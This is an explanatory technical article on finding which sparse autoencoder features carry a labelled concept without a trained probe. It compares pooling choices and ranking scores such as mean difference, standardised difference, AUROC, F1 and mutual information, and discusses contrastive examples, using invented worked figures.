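# Finding which sparse autoencoder features carry a labelled concept, without a trained probe

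## What does it mean for a feature to carry a labelled concept?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary entries are called features, or "latents" in many papers. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code, which has made sparse autoencoders a common tool in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often have labelled examples of a distinction, such as toxic and harmless comments, and want to know which of the thousands or millions of features carry it. One group of methods compares how strongly the features fire on the two kinds of example, without training a classifier.

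### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, contrasts the residual stream, which holds accumulated information, with the output of a single component, which reflects only that component's contribution.

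The individual numbers in the vector mean little by themselves. Sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model uses many more directions than the space has dimensions, so that the directions overlap slightly. The autoencoder tries to recover them. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number per feature:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

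Here x is the residual stream vector at one token, w_i and c_i are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The number a_i is the feature's activation on that token. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by a fixed vector d_i, the feature's decoder direction, and adds everything up. What the sum misses is an error:

$$x = b + \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

The vector b is a learned constant, the same for every token.

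A network trained only to reconstruct its input could use all its features on every token, and nothing would push any of them towards a recognisable meaning. Training therefore also favours using only a few features on each token. The older method penalises the total size of the activations, which shrinks all of them, including the useful ones. Partly for that reason, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero.

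Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error e. The error can also represent a concept. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained a classifier on the error alone to recognise harmful questions about bioweapons, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty leaves small remnants of each feature in the error. These preliminary results are a reason not to conclude from a failed search that the model lacks the concept.

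### Features come without names

A sparse autoencoder's training loss uses no labels, so its features are only numbered, and someone has to work out afterwards what, for example, feature 1,013,764 responds to. The usual method is to collect the texts on which the feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this method for general readers.

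That goes from a feature to a concept, but a researcher with a labelled distinction needs to go from the concept to a feature. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matches features to the many labels of a dataset, and gives a high score to features that fire on most occurrences of a label and on little else.

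There may be no single correct feature for a labelled concept. Feature splitting divides one human concept among several narrower features. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, an "animals" feature might not fire on dogs. For these reasons, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against taking an inactive feature to mean that the information is missing.

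### The labelled set, and how to get one number per text

A labelled set is a collection of examples, each marked 1 (positive, the concept is present) or 0 (negative). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One labels headlines by whether they ran on a newspaper's front page. Another labels athletes' names by whether their sport is basketball, so Jimmy Butler is a positive and Steve Balboni a negative. The negatives matter as much as the positives. A feature for athletes in general looks excellent if the negatives are random web text, but it is useless for telling basketball players from other athletes because it fires on both.

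Some labels apply to single tokens, such as whether a word is a verb or a character is part of a typo. Each feature also has one activation per token, so a researcher can compare the two directly. Most labels, however, apply to whole texts. A forty-token comment has one label but forty activations for each feature, so the researcher has to reduce those activations to a single number, which is called pooling. The common choices are the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and the value at the last token.

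Take the sentence "You idiot, read the manual." and three features with invented activations:

| Feature | You | idiot | , | read | the | manual | . | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on insults | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fires on almost everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires at the end of a rude sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |

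If we average each feature's activation over the tokens, the insult feature scores the same as a feature that fires regardless of topic. If we take the maximum instead, the insult feature scores clearly higher. If we use only the last token, the insult feature is inactive and the end-of-sentence feature scores highest.

A language model reads from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. The mean over tokens weights them all equally, so it dilutes a signal present on only a few. The maximum keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes these trade-offs for the model's own activations. In its tests, last-token pooling was best at detecting environmental content in text, while the maximum was best at detecting social and governance content. *Latent Terms* (2026), which builds a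 document-search system on sparse autoencoder features, reports slightly worse results from the maximum than from the sum over tokens, probably because the maximum ignores repeated weak activations.

Bricken and colleagues found that taking each feature's maximum activation over a prompt gives roughly 100 times as many active features as reading only the last token. Their feature classifiers did better with the maximum on machine-written test questions, but better with the last token on the set labelled "human". They think the extra features may have let the classifier overfit. A claim that a feature carries a concept is therefore incomplete unless it states how activations were pooled over the prompt.

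### What "without a trained probe" excludes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot x + c)$$

from an activation vector x. The function g turns the result into a prediction, and training fits the weights w and the constant c to the labelled set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early use of such classifiers, and of the word "probe" for them. An accurate linear probe shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the activations.

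A difference-of-means vector needs no fitting. One averages the activation vectors of the positives, does the same for the negatives, and subtracts: v = μ₊ − μ₋. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a method that uses this vector as a probe direction, so the word "probe" does not always imply training. The vector also has a simple relation to the features. Put the reconstruction equation into both averages, and the constant b cancels:

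$$v = \sum_i (\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})\, d_i + (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

Each coefficient is one feature's average activation on the positive examples minus its average on the negative examples. This equality holds for mean and last-token pooling, but not for max pooling, because different features reach their maxima on different tokens.

"Without a trained probe" means ranking the features without using fitted classifier weights. These methods are still supervised, because the labels determine which texts go into which average. A method can also train a probe after selecting the features. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, pick the features whose averages differ most between the classes, then train a probe on those few. The search by Gao and colleagues falls just outside the definition, because it fits a slope and an intercept to every feature before comparing them.

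### Prediction, readout and effect

"This feature carries toxicity" can be a claim about prediction, meaning that the feature's pooled activation separates toxic from harmless texts, including texts not used to choose the feature. It can be a claim about readout, meaning that a classifier that reads the activations relies on this feature, so deleting the term a_i d_i from x changes the classifier's output. Or it can be a claim about effect, meaning that editing the feature changes the language model's own output.

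A feature can easily predict a label without contributing to a probe's readout of it. If the probe's weights are perpendicular to the feature's decoder direction, deleting the feature leaves the probe's output unchanged. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) delete features and measure how far a probe's accuracy falls. This tests the features' causal effect on the probe, which is not part of the language model. The model itself may not use what the probe uses, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

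Templeton and colleagues tested prediction and effect separately for a feature that represents errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. They note that these results show only that the feature responds to bugs. To test its effect, they gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its highest observed activation, and the model made up an error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

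Other features pass the first test but fail the second. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that fires strongly on the word "primary". It should be close to an ideal detector for the label "this text contains the word primary". Yet strengthening it hardly changed the probability of "primary" and its variants in the model's output. Low and medium settings did not steer the text towards the concept, and at a high setting the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". So the feature registers that the previous word was "primary" and influences what comes next, but does little to produce "primary" itself. Because a feature can affect words other than the one it detects, a claim about its effect has to specify the output.

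A feature can also promote words for a concept without firing most strongly on those words. Arad and colleagues show a feature that promotes words for hair when strengthened, although none of the tokens on which it fires most are words for hair. A search through activations on labelled texts could easily miss it.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) formalize the gap. Natural texts move the activations only in certain directions, but an edit can push them in others, where the observed data contain no information about the model's response. No score computed from activations and outputs alone can determine the size, or even the sign, of such an edit's effect. A feature's effect therefore seems to need its own test. Even a successful edit doesn't establish that the model normally uses the feature that way, since Lamsiyah and colleagues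 discuss a case in which the edit changed the model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

### Why avoid a probe at all?

One reason to avoid training a probe is a shortage of labels. A residual stream vector has thousands of coordinates, so with thirty labelled texts some linear rule will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels are, and a perfect fit is weak evidence. Templeton and colleagues compared features with directions they obtained by subtracting activations on the same handful of examples. They could not interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model, even where the feature succeeded. But they did not fit a classifier to get these directions, so the result counts against small samples more than against training. A shortage of positive examples also doesn't rule out using many negative ones. On spam and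 honesty detection, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes with one to ten positives did better, on average, with hundreds or thousands of negatives than with a balanced set, though they acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model.

Saving work is another reason, though I would not put much weight on it. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary only has to be trained once, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the relevant features, whereas each new probe could require its own dataset. This saves work when a researcher has hundreds of concepts and no labels. Once the labelled sets exist, most of that saving disappears, because fitting a linear probe to stored activations takes little compute.

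The more serious worry is that a probe can score well by learning a shortcut. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes probes that memorise which words go with which label, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) cautions that a probe for grammatical categories may track word identity. In the bioweapons work of Bricken and colleagues, requests for academic formatting ("2000 words", italics) appeared mostly with harmless questions in the training data. When the team added such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training a probe to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. This probe's weights point partly along gender, so any score that uses them will favour features for gender.

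This problem remains without a probe, because the shortcut is already in the labelled set. In the same biographies, a feature for women fires on the nurses and not on the professors, so its average activation differs between the two classes as much as that of a feature for nursing.

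## How can features be ranked from their activations on labelled examples?

After pooling, each feature has one number per labelled text. Scoring a feature means comparing its activations on the positives with those on the negatives. Different scores measure the gap in different ways, so they can rank very different features at the top.

Take an invented labelled set of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and three invented features with these pooled activations:

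| Feature | On the 1,000 positives | On the 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 on 70% of texts, otherwise 0 | 2 on 5% of texts, otherwise 0 |
| B | always above zero: mean 20, standard deviation 6 | always above zero: mean 18, standard deviation 6 |
| C | 5 on 10% of texts, otherwise 0 | always 0 |

Most people would pick A as the toxicity feature. B fires on every comment, slightly more strongly on the toxic ones. C fires on 10% of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones, so it could be a feature for one particular slur.

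### Differences between averages

The simplest score is the mean difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}$$

Feature A averages 1.4 on the positives (0.7 × 2) and 0.1 on the negatives (0.05 × 2), so its mean difference is 1.3. C's is 0.5, and B ranks first with 2.0, although that is small for a feature whose activation usually varies by 6 between texts.

This score is older than the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed it for neurons, the individual coordinates of a model's internal vectors, and called it Probeless. They studied grammatical attributes, some of which have more than two values, so they add up the gaps between all pairs of values:

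$$r_i = \sum_{z, z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|$$

Here q_i(z) is the average activation of neuron i over the words with value z. In a language with three genders, the score adds the gaps between masculine and feminine, masculine and neuter, and feminine and neuter. The same formula would suit a label with more than two values, such as one covering ten professions.

The mean difference is the right score for finding which features make up the difference-of-means vector, because it is each feature's coefficient in that vector. B contributes more to the vector than A. Scores are comparable only if all decoder directions have the same length. Otherwise, doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction would double its score without changing the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling every decoder direction to length one after each training step. For other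 autoencoders, one can multiply the mean difference by the length of d_i.

If we want a feature that separates the two classes, we need to compare the gap with the feature's ordinary variation. The standardised difference, or Cohen's d, does this:

$$d_i^{\text{std}} = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{(n_+ - 1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_- - 1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}$$

Here n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two classes, and s_i⁺ and s_i⁻ are the feature's standard deviations within them. A's variance is 0.84 on the positives and 0.19 on the negatives, so its pooled standard deviation is 0.72 and its score is 1.81. B scores 2/6, or 0.33, and C scores 0.47.

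In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this as their main score to find features that respond to step-by-step reasoning. Among the features they selected in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average activation on ordinary text was 416 but the median was 26. A few features therefore have much larger activations than the rest, and a ranking by raw mean difference would mostly pick those.

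For a feature that always fires at the same strength, the strength cancels out of the standardised difference. If C fired at 50 instead of 5, its mean difference would rise to 5.0 and put it ahead of both A and B, but its standardised difference would still be 0.47. What matters is how many positives the feature covers. If it fires on a share p of the positives and on no negatives, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}$$

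when the classes are equally large. This gives 0.47 for p = 10% and 1.41 for p = 50%. The standardised difference therefore suits a search for one feature that covers most of a concept, and it is a poor way to find narrow features like C.

Two other common statistics produce the same ranking. One is the correlation between the feature's activation and the label, coded as 1 and 0. With equally large classes it is

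$$r_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{std}}}{\sqrt{(d_i^{\text{std}})^2 + 4}}$$

or 0.67 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.23 for C. The other is the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the classes by the variation within them. For two classes it equals the square of the standardised difference times n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋), so it ignores the sign but otherwise gives the same order. Correlation has the practical advantage that it also works for labels on a scale, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 10.

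### Counting how often a feature fires

Another approach ignores how strongly a feature activates and counts only the texts on which it fires. The score is the frequency difference f_i⁺ − f_i⁻, where f_i⁺ and f_i⁻ are the fractions of positive and negative texts on which feature i fires. It is 0.65 for A, 0.10 for C and 0 for B, because B fires on every text. This is a simple way to filter out features that always fire, but it also removes any whose activation strength indicates the concept.

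The frequency ratio divides instead of subtracting. A fires 14 times as often on toxic comments as on harmless ones, B equally often, and C infinitely more often, since it never fires on a harmless comment. To avoid dividing by zero, Ma and colleagues add a small constant:

$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{f_i^{+} + \epsilon}{f_i^{-} + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.01$$

This constant can change the ranking. With ε = 0.01, A ranks above C, at 11.8 to 11.0. With any ε below about 0.009, C ranks first, and at 0.001 its ratio is 101 against 13.7 for A. A reported frequency ratio should therefore include the constant used. The definition of "fires" also matters. Ma and colleagues count a text only if the feature's maximum activation exceeds half a baseline standard deviation or 0.01, whichever is larger, to exclude very weak activations.

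The ratio is useful when false alarms are a serious problem, or when a concept might be split among many narrow features. Ten features like C, each firing on a different tenth of the toxic comments, would together identify all of the toxic comments with no false alarms. Ranking by standardised difference would place each of these features far below A.

F1 takes both false alarms and misses into account. We choose a cutoff and treat every text above it as a predicted positive. Precision is the share of predicted positives that really are positive, recall is the share of real positives that the feature catches, and

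$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With a cutoff at zero, A catches 700 toxic comments and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.93, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.80. C has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.10, which gives an F1 of 0.18. B flags every comment, so its recall is 1, its precision 0.5 and its F1 0.67.

B's F1 of 0.67 is what we would get by calling every comment toxic, and raising B's cutoff doesn't noticeably improve it. This baseline depends on the mix of classes. If there were 10,000 harmless comments instead of 1,000, B's F1 would fall to 0.17 and A's to 0.64, while C's would stay at 0.18 and overtake B's, even though the features themselves hadn't changed. F1 is therefore most useful when the labelled set has the same mix of classes as the texts the feature will be used on.

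Precision and recall are often more informative separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use them as evidence of how broadly a neuron responds. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something more general than the label, or to several unrelated things, while the reverse suggests that it responds to something more specific, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

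### Comparing texts in pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_i = P(a_i^{+} > a_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(a_i^{+} = a_i^{-})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The example has a million pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless comment. Feature A has a higher activation on the toxic comment in 665,000 pairs, a higher activation on the harmless one in 15,000, and equal activations in 320,000. Counting each tie as half gives A a value of 0.825. B gets 0.59 if its activations are roughly normally distributed, and C gets 0.55.

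Ties matter little for most classifiers, but they matter for sparse features, which are exactly zero on many texts. For C, 90% of all pairs are ties. The formula that Ma and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the positive example has the strictly higher activation. Read literally, it would give C a score of 0.10, which looks far worse than chance even though C never fires on a negative example.

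AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling or squaring them doesn't change it. Nor does it change systematically with the proportion of positives. It suits a researcher who wants a detector and will set the cutoff later. However, it gives low scores to features that rarely fire. If a feature never fires on negatives and fires on a share p of the positives, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2. C scores slightly below B here, despite its higher standardised difference, because C has a certain advantage in only a tenth of the positive-negative pairs, while B has a slight advantage across all of them.

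Tables that convert Cohen's d into AUROC can also give the wrong value. They usually assume normal distributions, for which a d of 1.81 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. Feature A reaches only 0.825 because it is zero on 30% of the toxic comments, and no cutoff above zero can detect those.

Biologists could use the same score on images. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the activations of a vision model and looked for wing features that distinguish butterflies of two species that mimic each other. They took each feature's maximum over the image and computed

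$$\text{selectivity}_i = 2 \left| \frac{U_i}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5 \right|$$

where U_i is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the number of pairs in which the first species has the higher activation. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives AUROC, so selectivity is AUROC stretched to run from 0 to 1, without a sign. In each of three pairs of mimics, the top feature corresponded to a trait that biologists already use to tell them apart, and so did 60–100% of the top five. An expert among the authors judged only five features per pair, so the percentages are coarse. Still, the search used nothing but species labels, and the labels name no part of the wing.

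### Mutual information and the one-feature fit

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reduces our uncertainty about the label. If we record only whether the feature fires, it is

$$I_i = \sum_{f, y} p(f, y) \log_2 \frac{p(f, y)}{p(f)\, p(y)}$$

where f is 1 if the feature fires and y is the label. With equally large classes, the label starts out with one bit of uncertainty. A removes 0.37 bits and C removes 0.05. Whether B fires is worth nothing, since it always does, but if we use its strength as well, it removes 0.02 bits. Here C beats B, the reverse of their order by AUROC. When C fires, we know the comment is toxic, whereas no typical value of B leaves us much surer than before.

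Unlike the other scores, mutual information doesn't depend on more activation meaning more of the concept. It would also give a high score to a feature with moderate activations on toxic comments and either very low or very high activations on harmless ones. But it doesn't show which class the feature goes with, so we have to look at the average activations to find out. It is also slow to estimate for continuous values. Gurnee and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method that took about 32 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the mean difference.

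The borderline case is the method that Gao and colleagues used in 2024. For every feature separately they fit a logistic curve with one weight w and one constant c, and they keep the feature with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i, w, c} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + c) + (1 - y) \log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + c)) \,\big]$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the curve gives positives a high probability and negatives a low one. The published formula omits the minus sign. This is a trained classifier, but a very small one. Its weight can only scale or flip a single feature's activation and, unlike the weights of an ordinary probe, can't depend on what other features do.

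In the example, the fit gives a loss of 0.44 for A, 0.66 for C and 0.68 for B, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%". Mutual information gives the same order, because for features this simple the lowest possible loss is exactly 0.69 minus the mutual information, if both are measured with natural logarithms. So the fit adds little to the mutual information, and it causes a small problem for C. Because C never fires on a negative, a larger weight always lowers the loss, and there is no best finite weight.

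Gao and colleagues wanted to grade autoencoders rather than find features. They reasoned that if a good autoencoder should contain a feature for a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text, its best feature should predict that label well. On their 61 tasks, the best features predicted the labels better than single coordinates of the residual stream did, and on GPT-4 the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training used no labels. They say the measure takes little compute but is noisy, and acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have.

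This score also differs from the others because its z_i is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets all but the k largest values to zero. A feature could therefore rank first because of differences among values that the autoencoder later discards. To learn when a feature fires, it is better to fit the curve to its final activations.

Here are all the scores together, with the highest-ranked feature for each:

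| Score | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Standardised difference | 1.81 | 0.33 | 0.47 | A |
| Correlation with the label | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.23 | A |
| Frequency difference | 0.65 | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| Frequency ratio, no constant added | 14 | 1 | infinite | C |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.55 | A |
| F1, cutoff at zero | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.18 | A |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.05 | A |
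| Loss of the one-feature fit (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.66 | A |

### How much does the choice of score matter in practice?

To compare ranking rules fairly, we have to test them with the same classifier, because a good classifier can do well even with a bad ranking. Earlier studies had trained a probe, ranked neurons by it, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that, in some of their tests, one type of probe did better with a random ranking, or even with its own ranking reversed, than another type did with its own ranking.

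Gurnee and colleagues made the most careful early comparison, on neurons in seven Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had more than 100 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether code is in Python or whether a person is a politician. Each rule picked up to eight neurons, and the team then trained a classifier on those and measured its F1 on new examples. These are the averages, taken at the best layer for each model and task:

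| Rule for choosing neurons | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a probe trained on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

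With one neuron, the mean difference did as well as any other method and took a tiny fraction of the time of the slowest. With eight, the two methods that consider neurons jointly did slightly better. This makes sense because a rule that scores each neuron separately can pick eight that all respond to the same texts, in which case the last seven add little. Scoring features separately has the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a fast score should be used first to find promising neurons and layers, then a slower method to improve and verify the choice.

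I would be careful about applying the tie between the mean difference and the F-statistic to sparse autoencoders. Before comparing the rules, the team kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer to save computing time, and only 50 for the method that needed the most computation. Every rule therefore chose from neurons already selected by mean difference, which probably also partly explains why random choice did so well. A layer of Pythia has between about 2,000 and 16,000 neurons, so the filter removed most of them in the larger models. In a dictionary of features, the same filter would keep B and might well remove C.

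Ma and colleagues ranked the same set of sparse autoencoder features by standardised difference, AUROC and frequency ratio, and took the top 100 from each ranking. The three lists overlapped substantially, but here too the features had been filtered first. Each had to have a standardised difference of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6, and a significant difference between the classes after correction for the number of features. In the invented example, B and C would both fail on AUROC, leaving only A to rank. The filter removes the kinds of feature on which the scores differ most, so the overlap shows only that the choice of score matters little among features that are already common and fairly clean. The scores might not agree on a whole dictionary.

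Such a filter can be sensible if the aim is a single good detector, but it can also be strict. For Gemma 2 9B, the counts that Ma and colleagues publish for one dataset add up to 78 features instead of 100, presumably because no others passed.

### The procedure, step by step

1. **Split the labelled texts.** Set one part aside for checking before looking at any feature. The two parts should not share near-copies of a text. Within a dataset, it also helps to limit how often one item occurs: for tasks about people, Gurnee and colleagues used each name at most three times, so that no single person could dominate the result.

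2. **Pool the activations.** The label usually suggests where to look. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over the whole excerpt to identify its language, used the last token for two-word phrases such as "social security", and used only the surname for facts about a person. They point out that averaging has a cost: on the averages for whole texts, a neuron for French nouns looks the same as one for French verbs. Ma and colleagues took the maximum, but cut every text to at most 64 tokens first.

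3. **Score every feature.** Drop the features that never fire on the labelled texts, since their standardised difference is zero divided by zero. There can be many of these: as Gao and colleagues note, only about a third of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were still active by the end of training.

4. **Choose the sign.** To find features for toxicity, keep the positive scores, because a large negative score belongs to a feature that fires more on harmless comments. To train a classifier on the selected features, use absolute values, as Kantamneni and colleagues do, since a classifier can give such a feature a negative weight. Absolute values also make sense if neither class is the "positive" one, as with the two species of butterfly.

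5. **Rank on the first part.** Keep a short list and fix everything else that depends on the data, including the cutoff for F1.

6. **Check on the second part.** Compute the same score again for the features on the list, with the same sign and cutoff, and report this second value. The first is usually too high, because a feature that comes first among thousands has often been lucky as well as good.

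The second part needs enough positives for the features in question to fire on at least some of them. With 20 positives, C has a 12% chance of firing on none of them and looking useless. With 100, that chance is negligible.

A new sample from the same source can only show that the ranking wasn't an accident of sampling. A different source is a harder test, and the results vary a lot. When Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual model by how well they separate singular from plural, the top 100 for Spanish and for French had 70 neurons in common, where chance would give 13. Ma and colleagues compared lists of 100 features from two reasoning datasets, in six layers of two Gemma 3 models, and found only 11 to 32 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance from 16,384 features, but at least two-thirds of each list depended on the dataset.

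The score matters as much as the rank, because some feature will always come first, even if none of them separates the labelled examples well. For example, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true factual statements from false ones. Small sets of neurons did poorly, and a classifier needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy.

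## What do contrastive examples add?

No score can separate profession from gender using the labelled biographies of professors and nurses. Likewise, if every toxic comment comes from a football forum and every harmless text from an encyclopaedia, each feature gets the same score for "toxic" as for "from the football forum". Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because separating the two concepts requires examples in which the two labels differ, such as harmless comments from the football forum.

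### Three ways to choose the examples

Assume, as a simplification, that a feature's pooled activation on a text is a sum of separate contributions:

$$a_i = \alpha_i\, y + \beta_i\, t + \gamma_i\, u + r_i$$

Here y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, t is 1 if the text is about football, u is its number of exclamation marks, and r_i covers everything else. The mean difference is then

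$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i(\bar{t}^{+} - \bar{t}^{-}) + \gamma_i(\bar{u}^{+} - \bar{u}^{-}) + (\bar{r}_i^{+} - \bar{r}_i^{-})$$

We want α_i, the effect of the concept itself. The choice of examples decides how much of the rest comes with it.

The easiest design takes positives and negatives from two unrelated corpora, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning texts and ordinary text. Any of the bracketed terms can then be large. With matched groups, the researcher picks negatives that resemble the positives on average in chosen properties, such as topic or source. This removes the bracketed terms for those properties but leaves the others. In a contrastive pair, each positive has its own negative, which differs in the concept and as little else as possible.

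This example uses three invented features. The first activates 2 higher on toxic texts, the second activates at 3 on texts about football, and the third rises by 1 with each exclamation mark. The toxic comments are 80% about football and average 2.5 exclamation marks. The encyclopaedia texts are 5% about football and have no exclamation marks. Harmless comments from the same forum, used for the matched groups, are 80% about football and average 1 exclamation mark. For the pairs, someone replaces the insult in each toxic comment with a neutral word.

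| Mean difference of the feature for | Unrelated corpora | Matched groups | Contrastive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Football | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With unrelated corpora, the insult feature comes last. Matching by topic removes the football feature, but nobody thought of matching the punctuation. The pairs remove both, and they would do the same for properties that nobody had listed. The difference within pair j is

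$$a_i(x_j^{+}) - a_i(x_j^{-}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_i(u_j^{+} - u_j^{-}) + (r_{ij}^{+} - r_{ij}^{-})$$

The topic has disappeared because t is the same in both texts. So has the part of r_i that they share.

The average of these differences over all pairs equals the ordinary mean difference, so using pairs doesn't require a new score, but it makes the estimate less noisy. For example, suppose a feature's activation varies between texts with a standard deviation of 6 and is 2 higher on average on the positives. With 100 unpaired texts per class, the standard error of that gap is 0.85. With 100 pairs whose activations correlate at 0.95, it falls to 0.19, because most of the variation comes from what the two texts in a pair share, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

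The γ_i term is the weak point. If the person who removes the insults also cuts the exclamation marks from 2.5 to 1, the exclamation feature again shows a difference of 1.5, whether there are 50 pairs or 5,000. Differences in length are worse because they can affect almost every feature. With maximum pooling, a feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens fires on 18% of 20-token texts and 33% of 40-token texts. If the toxic text in every pair has 40 tokens and the harmless one has 20, this feature shows a frequency difference of 0.15 even though it is unrelated to toxicity.

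Some unwanted differences within a pair are unavoidable, but they can be made to cancel out on average. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) uses pairs that repeat the same multiple-choice question, answered "(A)" in one example and "(B)" in the other. Only one of the answers shows a given behaviour. The letters are assigned at random, so "(A)" is the answer that shows the behaviour in about half the pairs. A feature for the letter A therefore has a large difference in every pair, but the difference is positive in some pairs and negative in others, so its average is near zero.

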